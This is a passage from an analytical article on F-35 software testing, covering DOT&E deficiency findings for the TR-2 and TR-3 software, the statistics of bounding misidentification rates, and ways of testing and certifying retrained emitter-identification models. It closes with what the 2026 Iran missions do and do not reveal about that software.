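In February 2024, the operational testers halted tests of 30R08 because of two critical deficiencies and generally unstable software. They allowed limited testing again in October, but dedicated trials began only in September 2025. During fiscal 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six in the most severe category.

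Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing (repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing else broke). The newest version was more stable, but DOT&E had too few test results to judge whether 30R08 was effective in combat.

The TR-3 software was further behind, although it was only meant to run the TR-2 functions on new computers. Its latest version, 40R02, was not suitable for dedicated operational testing, which DOT&E now expected to start with 40R03. Developers had disabled some existing combat functions to make the software stable enough for deliveries to resume. By the end of September 2025, the services had received 158 F-35s with TR-3, none of which could be used in combat.

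A manufacturer can describe the same software differently. AIN's *Lockheed Martin F-35 TR3 Upgrade Approaches Combat Capability* (June 2025) reported that Lockheed Martin had completed its work on TR-3, apart from proving the reliability of one unspecified combat capability. *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause* (Losey, 2024) reported that the Pentagon was withholding $5 million per jet until the new aircraft could fly in combat.

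Press accounts have also confused the two lines of software. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied the phrase "predominately unusable" to TR-3. In the published report, the phrase describes 30R08, the TR-2 software, and means that testers could not use it for further operational tests during most of the year.

These findings don't include a rate of misidentification or the number of deficiencies that affected sensor fusion. Unstable software can still leave a pilot without the fused sensor picture. When the mission systems malfunction, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which DOT&E warned could have severe consequences in combat.

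Nobody knows how often resets happen. The F-35's maintenance database cannot log them automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all. If pilots reported one reset in four, a recorded rate of two per 100 flights would mean an actual rate of eight. DOT&E wants the database's replacement to record resets automatically. Wrong identifications would be even harder to count, because a pilot knows when a reset happens but may not notice a wrong identification.

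Some of the missing detail is in classified reports. The watchdog group POGO used a freedom-of-information request to obtain a redacted copy of DOT&E's (2024) assessment of Block 4 testing. Defense Daily wrote that DOT&E had found serious shortcomings in the aircraft.

Later reports show progress on the hardware but don't establish whether the software works. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) reported in June that a Navy depot had converted its first F-35Bs from TR-2 to TR-3. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lockheed Martin planned to start delivering combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026, three years late. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes biggest-ever F-35 deal* still listed major delays to TR-3 among the programme's problems in October 2026, when the Pentagon announced plans to buy at least 850 more F-35s.

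The F-22 entered service two decades ago, but its testers still lack some of the equipment they need. DOT&E's *F-22A* reports that no operational test of the aircraft has used the equipment that removes defeated participants from a mock battle. DOT&E therefore considered the tests of one recent software release inadequate and did not assess how effective the release was. The simulator could help test the F-22's planned new sensors, but nobody had funded a model of them. These gaps leave the F-22's effectiveness unproven, but they do not show that it performs badly.

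### What 300 correct identifications prove

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and the software identifies every target correctly. The result is encouraging, but the software could still have an error rate of almost 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

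p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large numbers of trials, this is roughly 3 divided by n.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single error in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%. Even a 1% error rate is high for identifying friendly aircraft. If software checked each of the roughly 41,000 coalition flights of the 2003 Iraq invasion once and was wrong 1% of the time, it would misidentify about 410 of them.

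The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers might collect 300 identifications from 15 flights with 20 tracks each. If the main causes of error, such as a navigation fault or unusual weather, affect every track on a flight, there are only 15 independent trials and the limit is 18%.

An overall figure of 1% can hide much higher limits for particular types of target. If 270 of the 300 targets were friendly or neutral and 30 were hostile, the limit for the hostile ones is 9.5%, because only 30 trials tested them. For a type of missile radar that appeared ten times, the limit is 26%.

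More trials cannot show how the system handles a threat that the tests leave out. Suppose the software is wrong on only 1% of the kinds of signal in the test, but in a war 5% of signals come from radar modes that nobody has recorded, and it gets 60% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then about 4%, and most of the errors come from the unrecorded modes. An opponent can choose which modes to keep secret until a war.

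Repeated attempts make a pass even weaker evidence of reliability. Software with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. If developers submitted 13 equally flawed versions, the chance that at least one would pass is 48%. There is no sign that F-35 testers accept software this way, but the example shows why they need to report failed attempts along with the successful one, and why a version that passes should face fresh trials.

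A simulator can run 30,000 trials far more cheaply than aircraft can fly them. The table would then suggest an error rate below 0.01%, but only in the simulator. Suppose testers compare the simulator with 150 live encounters, and the simulated and real identifications agree every time. By the same formula, the two could still disagree in up to 2% of cases. The real error rate could therefore be about 2%, however many more simulated trials the testers run.

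DOT&E recommends designing tests statistically to learn more from scarce flights. For example, testers might want to know how range, weather, jamming, formation size and radar mode affect identification. With two settings for each factor, there are 32 combinations, but a well-chosen 16 are enough to estimate the effect of each factor and of each pair of factors. This helps testers find the conditions in which the software is weak, but showing that an error is rare still takes thousands of trials.

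### Retraining in minutes, testing for months

In Project Overwatch, engineers retrained a model within minutes, between two flights, to add one class of emitter. 30R08 spent more than 45 months in flight testing, though it contained many more changes. A retrained model is a new version, so earlier trial results may no longer apply to it, but repeating 3,000 live encounters after every retraining would be impractical.

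Engineers have several ways to shorten the testing. The quickest is to run every new version on a fixed regression set, a collection of recorded signals with known answers. A computer could run 10,000 recordings in minutes. Testers should check the individual answers as well as the total, because a model that makes fewer errors overall can still fail on signals that its predecessor identified correctly. The deficiency reports on 30R08 show that this also happens in conventional software.

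A regression set contains only signals that somebody has already recorded. If developers use the same set for every version, they may also gradually adjust the model to suit it. Testers can keep part of the set secret and replace it from time to time, although new recordings of enemy radars are hard to get.

Developers can also limit what retraining may change, for example by freezing most of the network and adding one output for the new emitter. Even if none of the old weights change, the new output can change the label a signal receives. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave the first emitter 84%. If the new output scores 3.5 on the same signal, the new emitter gets 58% and the first drops to 35%.

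A stricter design would use the new output only when the old model returns "unknown". That would leave every existing identification unchanged, and it might have been enough for the SA-20 that the F-35 flagged but did not label in 2022. But it could not correct cases where the old model confidently misidentifies a signal. The new label would also be based on very few examples.

Another option, often called shadow mode, is to run the new model in flight and record its answers without showing them to the pilot or using them in fusion, so a mistake does no harm. The trials are realistic, but they accumulate slowly. If a squadron flies 20 times a day and each flight provides one independent encounter, 3,000 encounters take 150 days. Someone also has to determine afterwards what each emitter was. Because pilots never see the answers, shadow mode cannot show whether they would follow a wrong one.

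Monitoring can continue after pilots start using the model. If a unit verifies 100 identifications in the first two days, a model with a 1% error rate has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake among them, and a model with a 0.1% rate has a 10% chance. One early mistake is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the model is bad. Monitoring also finds errors only after they have reached the cockpit, and mostly on objects that somebody can identify later, which may exclude many hostile radars. DOT&E wants developers to build diagnostics into software so that problems show up early, and the unrecorded resets suggest that pilots' reports would not be enough.

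A squadron about to fly near a newly discovered missile radar might reasonably accept a lightly tested model, because the old one is almost certain to miss the threat. Accepting a lightly tested model would be harder to justify for a small gain in accuracy on familiar signals. In both cases, a commander would need to know which tests the new model had passed and which had not been run.

### Standards for learned software

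Civil aviation's strict standards for conventional software fit neural networks badly. The main standard, DO-178C, requires developers to write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and show that their tests have exercised the code. A neural network performs much the same calculations on every input, so a single test signal can exercise almost all of its code while revealing very little about how the network handles other signals. Developers also struggle to write the requirements, since they use machine learning largely because nobody can fully describe in rules what distinguishes one target from another.

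*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that a trained model's behaviour depends largely on data, whereas conventional software follows written instructions. Certifiers therefore have to examine the training data as well as the code. The paper, written by a group that included engineers from Airbus, Thales and the French defence procurement agency, lists seven main challenges, including estimating the probability of failure and showing that the data represent the conditions of use.

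To keep the problem manageable, Delseny and colleagues considered only models that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service. Overwatch's model presumably meets part of that condition, because it learned on the ground. But if engineers retrain it before each mission, the certifiers face a new model each time. The analysis by Delseny and colleagues would not cover a model that learns during a flight.

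In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on proposed guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation, and the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. Neither would settle whether a fighter's system is reliable enough. Military authorities approve military aircraft, and civil certification is mainly concerned with accidents, while a fighter's classifier must also work against an opponent who wants it to fail.

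The Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, in December 2024. In March 2026, its operational test office, DOT&E, announced that it would re-examine and overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals, so the 2024 rules may change. The office wants to combine results from contractors, developmental tests and early use in the field with those from operational trials. This would provide far more data, but some would come from the manufacturer, often under easier conditions than a mock battle. Simply adding 2,700 laboratory successes to 300 from realistic trials would not justify the 0.1% limit in the table.

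DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency also run a joint programme that models enemy systems. According to DOT&E, the models now include AI-driven threats for testing American electronic warfare systems that also use AI. Such models could show how well a trained classifier performs against a radar that adapts to it. Their realism depends on what intelligence agencies know about the real radars.

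The Pentagon does not appear to have published a maximum misidentification rate for the F-35. Without one, outsiders could not say whether the aircraft was reliable enough even if they had its test scores.

### What the missions over Iran reveal

F-35s flew many missions in the 2026 war with Iran. In September, Major General Brian Laidlaw said the aircraft had shown "without a doubt" how well it could perform in combat when properly resourced, according to Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026). He and Colonel Charles Fallon talked about availability, quick turnarounds, the variety of missions and the fast approval of new weapons. The article does not report how accurately the aircraft detected or identified threats.

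Readiness figures do not fill that gap, because they measure whether an aircraft can fly its missions, and a fully available jet can still mislabel a radar. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that American F-35s were able to perform all their missions only 25% of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 38% in 2021. Air Force officials partly blamed new jets that the programme had accepted before their software was ready, along with scarce parts and corrosion.

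Two combat incidents are more relevant. The Aviationist reported that by late March, an Israeli F-35I had shot down an Iranian Yak-130, a jet trainer that can carry weapons, and an Iranian surface-to-air missile had hit an American F-35, which landed safely. The public accounts do not explain how the Israeli pilot identified the Yak-130, or whether the American aircraft detected the missile and warned its pilot. The hit might reflect a missed warning, a late warning, or a missile that the pilot saw but could not avoid.

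The low losses are also hard to interpret. F-35s operated against Iranian air defences, and by late March none had been lost to enemy action. That is evidence that the aircraft, its crews and supporting forces could survive there, but it does not show how much the software contributed, because stealth, jamming, planning and earlier strikes on missile sites could all have reduced the danger. The Aviationist suggested that the F-35's presence may also have led Iranian crews to shut down their radars. That would have made the aircraft safer but given its software fewer signals to identify, so the war would be a weaker test of emitter identification than one would expect from the number of missions.

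The combat record probably also comes from the older software, since none of the TR-3 jets delivered by September 2025 were combat-capable, and there is no public report that a model like Overwatch's flew over Iran. The aircraft may have recorded the signals they detected and how the software labeled them. Analysts could compare those labels with intelligence on which Iranian systems were there and count the wrong identifications and missed radars, but no one has published such a count.
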